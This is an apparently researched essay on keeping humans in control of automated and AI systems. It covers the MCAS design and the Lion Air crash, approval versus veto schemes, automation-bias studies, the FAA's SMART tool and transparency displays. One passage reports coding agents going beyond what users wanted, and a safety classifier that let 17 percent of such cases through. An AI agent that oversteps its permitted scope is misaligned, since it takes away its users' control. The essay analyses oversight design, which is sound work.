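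Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment after the change and kept the rating for a false activation at "major", the second-mildest of four. KNKT found that the simulator tests behind the assessment had never let a false activation run to 2.5 degrees. The "major" rating allowed MCAS to rely on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. A "hazardous" rating would generally have required both.

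MCAS had no effective limit on how many times it could activate. If a pilot countered it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser, MCAS reset itself and could act again five seconds later from the stabiliser's new position. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully undo each movement.

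On other 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts any electric command that would trim the nose down. Boeing also disabled this interlock whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back.

Pilots knew almost none of this because their manuals and training didn't mention MCAS. Boeing reasoned that it worked automatically in the background and that crews would not expect to encounter it. An "AOA DISAGREE" alert should have appeared when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. About 20 percent of airlines had chosen the gauge, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

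### Eleven minutes over the Java Sea

Mechanics had fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. From take-off, the captain's control column vibrated, falsely warning of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. MCAS activated once the crew retracted the flaps. The captain countered it more than twenty times while the first officer looked for and began reading a checklist on unreliable airspeed, which the crew never completed. The captain then handed over control without mentioning the constant trimming.

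The flight recorder shows what followed. On its trim scale, one unit is one degree of stabiliser movement and zero is fully nose-down.

| Time (UTC) | MCAS pushes the nose down for | Trim falls to | First officer trims up for | Trim recovers to | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4, from 5.4 | 1 s | 3.5 | not stated |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 | 5 s in all | 3.4 | 65 lb |
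| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s | not stated | 93 lb |

No single activation moved the stabiliser more than 2.5 degrees, but together they moved it about five degrees in under a minute. The required pull passed 75 pounds, the most that regulations allow for brief two-handed use. The recording ended at 23:31:54.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the previous evening. That captain recognised the stabiliser problem after 12 activations and used two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. This took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, but Boeing's assessment had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within 3 seconds. The crew landed safely but did not report using the switches, so the next crew never learned of it. KNKT also lists poor maintenance records and weak crew coordination among the causes, and a better-coordinated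 crew might well have survived. Even so, the design made survival depend on a diagnosis that had taken the previous crew several minutes.

### What the redesign changed

The US aviation regulator approved a new version after a review lasting more than 22 months. The review (FAA, 2020) set the principle that safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after a foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. The same principle applies to the time any operator has to respond. The following table compares the accident with limits and displays that could have interrupted it.

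| Step in the accident | Limit or display | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads 21 degrees too high | MCAS ignores sensors that differ by more than 5.5 degrees (redesign) | MCAS never activates |
| The first crew and the mechanics can't identify the faulty sensor | "AOA DISAGREE" works on every aircraft (redesign) | Mechanics may find the fault overnight |
| The first activation moves the stabiliser 2.3 degrees | 0.6-degree limit (original design) | A push about a quarter as large, though repeats still add up |
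| MCAS acts again after each correction | One activation for each high-angle event (redesign) | One push instead of more than twenty |
| Successive pushes leave the trim near zero | MCAS stops while the pilots still have enough control through the column (redesign) | The first officer can hold the nose up |
| The captain hands over without mentioning the trimming | A running count of MCAS activations (in neither design) | The first officer may know to keep trimming |

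The sensor check alone would almost certainly have prevented this accident. It would not help if both sensors failed in the same way, perhaps because a flock of birds damaged both. The limits on repetition and position would matter in that case. A separate monitor now compares the two flight control computers and stops erroneous stabiliser commands, including some caused by a fault in a single computer chip.

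Boeing chose the 5.5-degree margin to allow for sensor tolerances and normal airflow differences between the two sides of the fuselage. When the sensors disagree by more than that, the aircraft loses MCAS and the related speed-trim function. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* calls both useful but unnecessary to fly the aircraft. Switching them off is therefore acceptable, but it wouldn't be for a function the aircraft needed to stay in the air.

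The displays are weaker protection than the limits. The "AOA DISAGREE" checklist gave pilots no action to take, so the alert would mainly have helped them understand the situation. The second crash shows that procedures also guarantee little. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for this kind of failure. According to preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, the Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches but found that manual trim wasn't working.

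### DeepMind's cooling controller

At Google's data centres, operators set the boundaries before software took control of the cooling. In 2016 the company and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended more efficient cooling settings. Operators learned from it but found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, much as Swissgrid's staff later did. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which changed the settings itself.

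Every five minutes, this system read thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence, which is a strict form of the advice for office software to "scope services when in doubt". It then checked the remaining actions against constraints the operators had written, and the data centre's local controller checked the chosen commands against its own constraints. If the AI violated a constraint or an operator switched it off, control returned smoothly to the conventional rules that had previously run the cooling.

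Unlike MCAS, this arrangement placed some of its limits in a separate local controller, which also had a complete, familiar way to run the plant without the AI. Cooling also leaves room for error, and a decision every five minutes is fast enough.

DeepMind gave up some energy savings by deliberately confining the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Savings still rose from 12 percent to around 30 percent over nine months. These figures come from the developers and don't count rejected commands or operator interventions, so they are better evidence of efficiency than of safety.

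By 2026, people wanted AI to control general-purpose robots as well as tune cooling plants, but the safeguards had not kept up. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 models that can control robots handling objects. The models are broadly trained and can be adapted to many tasks. The researchers, two of them at Siemens, rated each model on 149 criteria for industrial use. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements, and the researchers checked its work against experts.

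Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and each tended to do well in only one area. The survey concludes that industrial use now depends less on benchmark scores than on combining safety, real-time operation and reliable perception in systems that people can audit. The survey cannot show how often such robots would fail in a factory, but it suggests that a company adopting one in 2026 would have to supply many of the controls that limit the robot's actions. Narrower systems, such as Swissgrid's Optimizer, had already moved from giving advice to taking action by then.

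### How limits fail

Small permitted actions can add up, as they did with MCAS. A grid AI that may move two lines per action can move twelve in six actions and leave the network in an arrangement that nobody would have approved as a single step. A second limit, measured from a fixed reference such as the arrangement at the start of the shift, can prevent this. Only a deliberate decision should reset that limit, whereas MCAS reset when pilots corrected it, as they naturally would.

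The hidden faults that Bainbridge described become visible when the automation reaches a limit. For example, as a filter clogs, a cooling controller might raise its fan speed by two percentage points an hour, from 60 percent at midnight to 98 percent at 19:00, keeping the room at 24 °C all day. At 20:00 the fan would reach its limit of 100 percent and the temperature would start to climb, twenty hours after the fault began. A graph of fan speed would have shown the trend by morning, but an operator who watched only the temperature would have had no reason to worry until the fan reached its limit.

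Operators may also not know what the limits are, or may rely on limits that no longer exist. The size of an MCAS command varied with speed and angle of attack, so even an attentive pilot could hardly have worked out its limits from experience. Pilots who knew earlier 737s could reasonably have expected that a sensor disagreement would trigger an alert and that pulling back would stop nose-down trim. Both expectations were wrong on this aircraft, and nothing in the cockpit showed this.

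### What the interface must show about limits

Operators need to know the current value of each limit, how much of it the AI has used, what will happen when the AI reaches it, and what resets it. For the grid AI, one line could be enough: "3 of 4 switching actions used since 12:00; after the fourth, the AI only proposes; shift supervisor can reset." For the fan, the display should show its speed, its ceiling and the recent trend. A fan running at 90 percent and rising two percentage points an hour will reach 100 percent in five hours.

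The display should also show details specific to each kind of limit. For a size limit, it should show the total change since the fixed reference, because the last action alone can be misleadingly small. For operating conditions, it should name the condition that has excluded the AI, such as "Substation 14 under maintenance". For a sensor check, it should show both readings and the function that has stopped because they disagree. It should also show the reason for an interlock, when a rate limit will permit the next action, and when a permission expires.

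The display should also clearly show when somebody has disabled or changed a limit. If a software update raises the AI's limit from two lines per action to five, operators should learn about the change and the reason for it before their next shift. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the wider MCAS range but did not update the stabiliser safety document, so the regulator's flight-control specialists may not have known about it.

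The screen should also show commands that the checker rejects or reduces. One rejection may mean little, but thirty in an hour, when two is usual, suggest that the model or one of its sensors has gone wrong, even if every command that reached the equipment was within its limits.

Showing every limit at once could easily overwhelm an operator, since twenty kinds of action with seven limits each would produce 140 readings. Most limits can stay one click away while the AI is far from reaching them. The main display should show the few limits that the AI is approaching or has reached, any that somebody has switched off, and the running total of what the AI has changed.

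## Asking for approval, allowing a veto or only notifying

An AI that stays within its limits can still choose a bad action, so designers have to decide how to involve a person in each action. With approval, the AI acts only after someone agrees. With a veto, it announces an action and goes ahead unless someone objects in time. With notification, it acts and then reports what it did. Human-factors researchers call approval "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception".

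### What silence means

In the grid example, the AI forecasts an overload at 15:00 and the operator must decide by 14:50. Suppose the AI sends its proposal at 14:30, but the operator is on the phone about another fault until 15:05. If the switching needs approval, nothing happens and the line overloads. If the operator can only veto it, the AI switches the lines at 14:50, even if the plan is bad. If the AI only has to notify the operator, it starts switching at 14:30.

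| | Approval | Veto | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the operator needs | Enough to notice, judge and answer before the deadline | The same, if the operator is to catch a bad action | None beforehand, but enough afterwards to limit the damage |
| Workload | A check and an answer for every proposal | A check for every proposal, an answer only for objections | Reading reports, often several at once |
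| Result of silence | The AI does nothing | The AI acts | The AI has already acted |
| Likely failure | A good action comes too late, or the operator agrees out of habit | A bad action goes ahead unseen | Nobody reads the report |

Replacing approval with a veto saves a careful operator only the click to approve each proposal, because they still have to examine it.

If the operator doesn't answer, the AI waits when it needs approval and acts when the operator only has a veto. The veto is therefore the better default only when the AI is sure enough to pass the earlier threshold for acting alone. How often operators miss messages affects how much the choice matters, but not which default is better. A company that wouldn't trust the AI to open a breaker by itself shouldn't let it open one after an unanswered message either.

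This assumes the AI is as reliable when the operator is silent as at other times. That is optimistic, because operators are most likely to miss a message when several things are going wrong at once, and a learned model may also be least reliable then.

An acknowledgement button removes some of the ambiguity by letting operators show that they have seen a proposal without implying that they agree with it. If nobody acknowledges the proposal within two minutes, the system can call a second operator, and it need not treat the silence as consent.

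### Two-step commands

Substations already use a kind of confirmation called select-before-operate. In IEC 61850, an international standard for substation communication, the control room first sends a "select" command that names one breaker. The device checks that it can accept the command and that nobody else has reserved the breaker, then reserves it and replies. The control room then sends an "operate" command, which the device rejects if it doesn't match the selection or arrives after a timer has run out.

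The two steps protect against garbled messages and slips of the hand. An operator who meant to open breaker 14 but clicked on 41 can see 41 highlighted on the screen before anything moves. The steps don't protect against a bad plan, because an operator who wrongly believes that breaker 14 should open will complete both steps correctly.

Software can also send both the select and operate commands itself, a fraction of a second apart. This still catches corrupted messages, but it involves no human judgement. A company could let the AI send the select command and leave the operate command to a person, but the reservation typically lasts for seconds, and a longer one would stop other operators from using the breaker. A person therefore has to review the action before the AI selects the breaker.

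### What a request must contain

Pilots often approve automated actions that conflict with what they are trying to do. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction contained incompatible goals or because the automation proposed an inappropriate way to carry it out.

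The pilots had the authority to refuse, but they often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. A person who has asked for one change looks for that change, finds it and agrees. The researchers planted a conflict in every descent, so the results don't measure how often pilots approve bad actions in ordinary flying.

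A request should therefore list everything the command will change, including effects the operator didn't ask for. For the grid AI, it might contain:

| Part of the request | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Move two lines from busbar A to busbar B | The operator doesn't know how much they are approving |
| Target | Lines 22 and 25 at Substation 14 | The operator may have another substation in mind |
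| Expected effect | Line 31 falls from 1.08 to 0.91, but line 19 rises from 0.74 to 0.93 | The operator sees the benefit without its price |
| Alternatives | Reduce a power station's output by 60 megawatts, or wait for the 14:40 forecast | The operator can only say yes or no |
| Deadline | 14:50, and without an answer nothing switches | The operator may study a good plan for too long |

Olson and Sarter's pilots would probably have missed a detail like the rise on line 19. The rise may be harmless, but an operator who knows that a crew is about to take a parallel line out of service would reject the plan because of it. Showing the AI's reasons can also help, though explanation displays have their own problems.

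Approval should also cover only the exact action requested. If the AI revises its plan from two lines to three after the operator agrees, it has to ask again.

### Experts who accept wrong advice

There is better data from medicine than from control rooms on how people respond to wrong advice, because medical researchers can plant errors in test cases without harming anyone. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with a language model's recommendations. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

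The group that received only sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group that received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. Because the second group's other three recommendations were sound, the errors probably lowered scores on the affected cases by more than the average difference. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the doctors were clearly still susceptible to errors after it.

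Experience gives some protection against following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced chose correctly 46 percent of the time and the least experienced 20 percent.

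Other experiments have found a smaller effect. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of 7 percent, and the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experts had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may partly explain the low rate.

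The three studies differ too much in task and scoring to give a single figure for how often people catch a wrong recommendation. None of them gives much support to a company's assumption that its operators will catch nearly all wrong recommendations.

### A thousand proposals a day

Suppose a grid AI makes 1,000 proposals a day and 1 percent of them, or ten, are wrong. Four wrong proposals get through if the operator catches 60 percent of them, and eight get through if the operator catches 20 percent. At 30 seconds per proposal, one person would need 8 hours and 20 minutes to review them all, which is more than an eight-hour shift with no time for other work, so the lower catch rate seems more likely.

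Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Finding a hammer in a picture is much simpler than finding a flaw in a switching plan, but the operator faces the same temptation to stop looking early.

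The company could instead ask about only some of the proposals. Let s be the share of all wrong proposals that end up in the smaller group, c_few the operator's catch rate for that group, and c_all the catch rate when reviewing everything. The operator then catches s × c_few of all wrong proposals instead of c_all, so asking less often is safer when

s × c_few > c_all

With catch rates of 60 and 20 percent, s must exceed one third. The table shows four possibilities, assuming the AI carries out every proposal that nobody stops.

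| Policy | Wrong proposals the operator sees | Catch rate | Wrong proposals carried out | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 8 | 8 h 20 min |
| Ask about 100 well-chosen ones | 8 | 60% | 5.2 | 50 min |
| Ask about 100 at random | 1 | 60% | 9.4 | 50 min |
| Ask about all 1,000, with no loss of attention | 10 | 60% | 4 | 8 h 20 min |

So asking for fewer approvals does not by itself make the system safer. The random selection is worse than reviewing everything because most errors never reach the operator. If people could maintain a 60 percent catch rate all day, the company should ask for approval of every action, perhaps with more staff.

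The ten errors probably don't all matter equally. Suppose two of them would each cause 1,000 units of harm and the other eight 10 units each, for a total of 2,080. Asking about everything, with a 20 percent catch rate, prevents 416 units on average. Asking only about a group that contains the two serious errors would fail the test above, since 0.2 × 0.6 is only 0.12, but it would prevent 1,200 units on average. The share s should therefore measure expected harm instead of the number of errors. This also makes the group easier to select, because engineers usually know better which equipment is critical than which proposals are wrong.

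The remaining 900 proposals need some other safeguard. Authority limits can keep their effects small, or the company can decide that some of them aren't worth carrying out. Asking for approval of every proposal has another drawback, because operators also reject good proposals by mistake. An operator who wrongly refuses 2 percent of the 990 correct ones blocks about 20 useful actions a day.

### What an approval rate proves

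The approval rate barely distinguishes a fairly good reviewer from one who reads nothing. In the example above, an operator who catches 60 percent of the errors and never refuses a good proposal approves 99.4 percent of proposals. One who catches 20 percent of the errors approves 99.8 percent, and one who reads nothing approves 100 percent.

Coding agents are AI programs that edit files and run commands. Anthropic's *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of the permission requests from the company's own agent. Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

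Other published rates are lower, but they measure different decisions. GitHub Copilot's users accepted nearly 30 percent of its code suggestions, according to Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023). Watanabe and colleagues (2025) found that open-source projects accepted 83.8 percent of 567 sets of changes that developers had made with Claude Code. A programmer can ignore a suggestion and keep typing, and a project maintainer may take days to review a submission, whereas a permission request interrupts somebody who wants the task finished. These differences could easily explain the gap between 30 and 93 percent, even if people were equally vigilant in each case.

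The 93 percent approval rate is also ambiguous by itself. It could come from careful users refusing the 7 percent of requests that were unwanted, or from tired users refusing 7 percent more or less at random. To distinguish them, one must establish which requests were bad and then compare the refusal rates for good and bad ones.

Users also change how they supervise. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening, which resembles a move from approval to a veto. This suits programming work where files can be restored, but it would be risky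 in a substation.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces many approval requests with a second AI model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, this model blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, but it let through 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Whether this is safer than asking the user depends on how many of those cases a tired user would have stopped.

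### Remedies and their costs

The operator can form a judgement before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs of this kind reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance the most. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found another drawback in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

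This remedy also takes time. If each judgement takes two minutes, 100 requests take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and 1,000 take more than 33 hours. No operator can work out the best of a million switching arrangements beforehand. The operator could instead answer an easier question, such as which line is most at risk and whether it can wait an hour. The answer would still reveal a disagreement about the state of the network before the operator sees the plan.

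Grouping requests by risk saves more time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), twelve people in four workshops had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The study recorded participants' opinions of these approaches, so it doesn't establish that selective checking caught more errors, and grading exams is very different from running a plant.

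Grouping actions for approval can fail in two ways. One careless click can let through every error in a group of 50 routine actions. A dangerous action may also end up in the routine group, particularly if the AI sorts actions by its own confidence. Sorting by the equipment involved and the possible damage is safer, because a miscalibrated model can't change them.

The company can also insert test cases, as airports do. Screening software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and afterwards tells the screener that the weapon was artificial. In the grid example, eight of the 100 requests are wrong. Adding ten wrong requests as tests would raise the share of wrong requests from 8 to about 16 percent and take five minutes a day. After 20 working days, the company would have 200 tests and could estimate a catch rate of 60 percent to within about seven percentage points.

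An operator who suspects a test may respond slowly to a real emergency, and planted errors resemble only those that somebody has thought of. If an operator approves a test action, a separate check must stop it from reaching the equipment. Operators should know that the tests exist, because discovering a secret programme would probably damage their trust in the company.

Reducing the need for requests may help more than any of these. Anthropic reported in 2025 that restricting which files and network connections Claude Code could reach cut permission requests by 84 percent in its internal use. The restrictions removed the reason for asking, as an authority limit can in a control room.

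### The FAA's SMART system

The largest current test of approval in a safety-critical setting is in American air traffic management. The FAA, which runs air traffic control and regulates aircraft, began using an AI tool called SMART in the Washington area on 21 September 2026. The agency's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls it a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. It predicts congestion from airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, then recommends routes and departure times. Air Space Intelligence developed it under a broader 12-year contract worth $875 million.

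*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to use them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A recommendation takes effect only if a facility chooses to use it, so this is approval rather than a veto. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) quotes Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, as saying of the people who receive the recommendations, "they are the decider".

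This arrangement gives people time to think, because the system makes plans before flights depart, and controllers can still separate aircraft if a plan turns out badly. Several reviews may also catch more bad recommendations than a single review, but only if each reviewer checks. If three reviewers each independently caught 60 percent of bad recommendations, only 6.4 percent would get through, but 40 percent would if the second and third assumed that the first had checked. Each handover also takes time, while SMART keeps updating its forecasts, so a recommendation may be out of date by the time a local manager sees it.

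On 10 November the FAA expanded SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. By the agency's count, SMART had by then contributed to 180 reroutings, which on average shortened each flight by 10 minutes and saved almost 80 gallons of fuel. Reviewing them should not have overwhelmed anyone, since they averaged fewer than four a day over the 50 days since the launch. But these efficiency figures don't show how many recommendations people rejected or whether reviewers caught any bad ones. Nationwide use could also bring far more recommendations than the Washington trial did.

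The controllers' union objects mainly to how the FAA introduced the system. The union says it had no part in the design, testing or implementation (Daleo, 2026, *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). It isn't against such a tool. Its president, Nick Daniels, had said in April that "humans will separate airplanes" but that controllers lacked a system for managing the airspace before the day begins (AVweb, *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*). Leaving controllers out matters for safety as well as for labour relations, because they know which reroutes would cause trouble in their own sector even if they look sensible on a national map.

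In October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the Washington trial until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* that they asked how SMART would perform in severe weather or during equipment outages, and who would be accountable if a recommendation contributed to an accident. They also asked whether controllers could override a recommendation that local managers had accepted, and how the agency recorded such decisions. House Democrats separately requested an audit from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

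The FAA answers that SMART only makes recommendations, that FAA staff keep the authority to refuse them, and that the software neither controls aircraft nor replaces controllers. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who had been sceptical, said a conversation with the FAA's administrator eased some of his worries. But the agency expanded the system after 50 days, though it had planned a 90-day evaluation, and its announcement of the expansion didn't address the questions about testing and training.

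Three days after the expansion, a communications failure led the FAA to halt departures across the country for more than four hours. Officials found no link to SMART and blamed overloaded switches and routers in ageing telecommunications equipment, though they were still investigating the underlying cause that evening. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). That separation makes the FAA's position credible, and the timing alone is not evidence against it.

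The separation can't prevent a bad recommendation from affecting controllers' work if people accept it. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had yet to receive substantive evidence that the FAA had properly validated SMART before the expansion. They asked what data the agency had used and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who questioned the pace of deployment. If those reports are true, approval may work less well, because staff who fear punishment for questioning the system may also hesitate to reject its recommendations.

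## Showing what the AI is doing, why and what comes next

An operator who has until 14:50 to judge a switching plan depends on what the screen shows about it. Human-factors researchers use "transparency" to mean how far the interface shows what the automation is doing, why, what it expects next and how sure it is. But designers of remote-controlled robots use the same word for technology so unobtrusive that the user stops noticing it. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call the first "seeing into" automation and the second "seeing through" it.

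Hiding automation is sometimes reasonable. Electronic stability control silently corrects a car that is losing its grip, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers almost never have to correct it, so they don't need a display of its reasoning. Boeing took the same approach with MCAS, and pilots ended up struggling against a system they didn't know existed. Grid operators need to see an AI's reasoning because they have to judge its proposals.

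### Three levels of transparency

The best-known model comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides the information shown to the operator into three levels. Level 1 is the automation's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is the outcome it predicts, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty.

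The levels match the three parts of situation awareness in Mica Endsley's theory. In her theory, each part builds on the one before, but a display can skip a level. For example, Chen and colleagues say an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust, since an operator who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

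For the grid example, the display might extend the earlier approval request like this:

| Level | What the display shows | The operator's question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move lines 22 and 25 to busbar B at Substation 14. Nothing has switched yet. | What will change, and has it started? |
| 1 | Goal: keep line 31 within its limit at 15:00 | What is this for? |
| 2 | Cause: rising wind output, from the 13:45 forecast | What is the problem, and how old is the information? |
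| 2 | Assumes lines 19 and 20 both stay in service | Is the AI missing something I know? |
| 2 | Rejected: cutting a power station's output by 60 megawatts, which costs more | Why not do something else? |
| 3 | Line 31 at 0.91 and line 19 at 0.93. Without action, line 31 at 1.08. | What happens if I agree, and if I don't? |
| 3 | Chance of overload: line 31, 4 percent; line 19, 8 percent | How sure is this? |

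With level 1 alone, the operator can check that the command names the right equipment but can't tell whether the plan is any good. The assumption about lines 19 and 20 may be the most useful entry in the table. Suppose a crew has just phoned to say it will take line 20, which runs parallel to line 19, out of service at 14:45. The operator can't tell from the projected figure of 0.93 that line 19 could then overload, because the AI calculated that figure with line 20 in service.

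The percentages in the last row are based on assuming that errors in the projected loadings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Line 19 is projected to be 0.07 below its limit, or 1.4 standard deviations, which leaves an 8 percent chance of an overload. The chance for line 31 is 4 percent with the plan and about 95 percent without it. So the plan replaces a nearly certain overload with a risk of at most 12 percent that either line overloads. An operator who saw only line 31's loading fall from 1.08 to 0.91 would probably conclude that the problem was solved.

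These percentages cover only the errors that the model allows for. They do not include the crew at line 20.

People may not like seeing uncertainty, even when it helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested an interface for managing unmanned vehicles and found that operators performed better when the display showed uncertainty, but seemed to find it less usable. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that showing uncertainty did not increase trust any further. A company that chooses its display by asking operators which they prefer might therefore leave out something useful.

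### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

In a common type of transparency experiment, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong, vary how much of the reasoning behind it they show, and count how often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several unmanned vehicles using software that recommended a plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the software was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response time did not increase. These errors resemble the one about line 20, since the person could know something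 the software had not considered.

Later experiments used a similar task and measured separately how often people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy might discover them. The software's recommendation was right 75 percent of the time. For half the missions, the display also included bar charts showing how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had factored in.

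The extra detail helped participants accept correct advice. The effect was 0.70 standard deviations in one group and 0.57 in another (0.5 counts as medium). Participants also reported slightly less workload and made decisions faster overall. But they rejected no more of the wrong advice than before, and they became more inclined to agree with the software in general.

An improvement of this kind can look better than it is. Suppose that 75 of 100 proposals are right, and that an operator accepts 60 of those and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. A more detailed display then raises the number of right proposals accepted to 66 and changes nothing else. Correct decisions rise from 75 to 81. The standard measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong also rises. It is

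d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Here d′ goes from 1.09 to 1.43, but ten wrong proposals still go through, exactly as before. With the costs used earlier for a non-urgent breaker, the six extra acceptances save 60 units, and the ten errors cost 100,000.

The display may explain part of this result. When the software failed to account for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the bar chart, so participants could notice the error only by comparing the chart with the map. A green border also marked the vehicle that the software rated better, even when it was wrong. It would help if the grid display automatically compared the AI's assumptions with the maintenance schedule and marked any mismatch in red.

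### Details on demand

Students who could choose when to see a detailed display were no more accurate than when the experimenters chose the display for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) report this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which tested whether people would study the details more closely if they had to ask for them. The 73 students in the first experiment chose the detailed display on 39 percent of missions, and the 88 in the second chose it on 43 percent. In the second experiment, 21 students never opened it.

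In the first experiment, participants asked for details more often on missions they expected to be difficult. They did not ask significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money (40 percent versus 37 percent). If operators behave the same way, they will sometimes approve a dangerous action that looks easy without opening the evidence against it.

The researchers then pooled six experiments that had used the vehicle task. When the detail was always visible, people accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster, felt less workload and had more trust. They did not reject more of the wrong advice. Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021) had even found that people rejected less of the wrong advice when they saw more detail.

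Practice also seems to matter. In the second of the 2025 experiments, the detailed display had no advantage over the sparse one in participants' first block of missions, but a medium-sized advantage in their third. An operator who finds a new display useless in the first week may therefore be judging it too soon.

### Confidence labels

The 2024 vehicle experiment also showed half the participants a confidence label on each recommendation, either "highly" confident (90 percent) or "somewhat" confident (60 percent). The labels had no overall effect on accuracy. When the label showed lower confidence, participants rejected more of the right advice as well as more of the wrong advice, and they took longer to decide.

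In an older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less likely to follow wrong advice if they could see the system's confidence change. But low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 percent of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it. Advice that is right 60 percent of the time is harder to use, because someone who always rejects it will be wrong more often than right.

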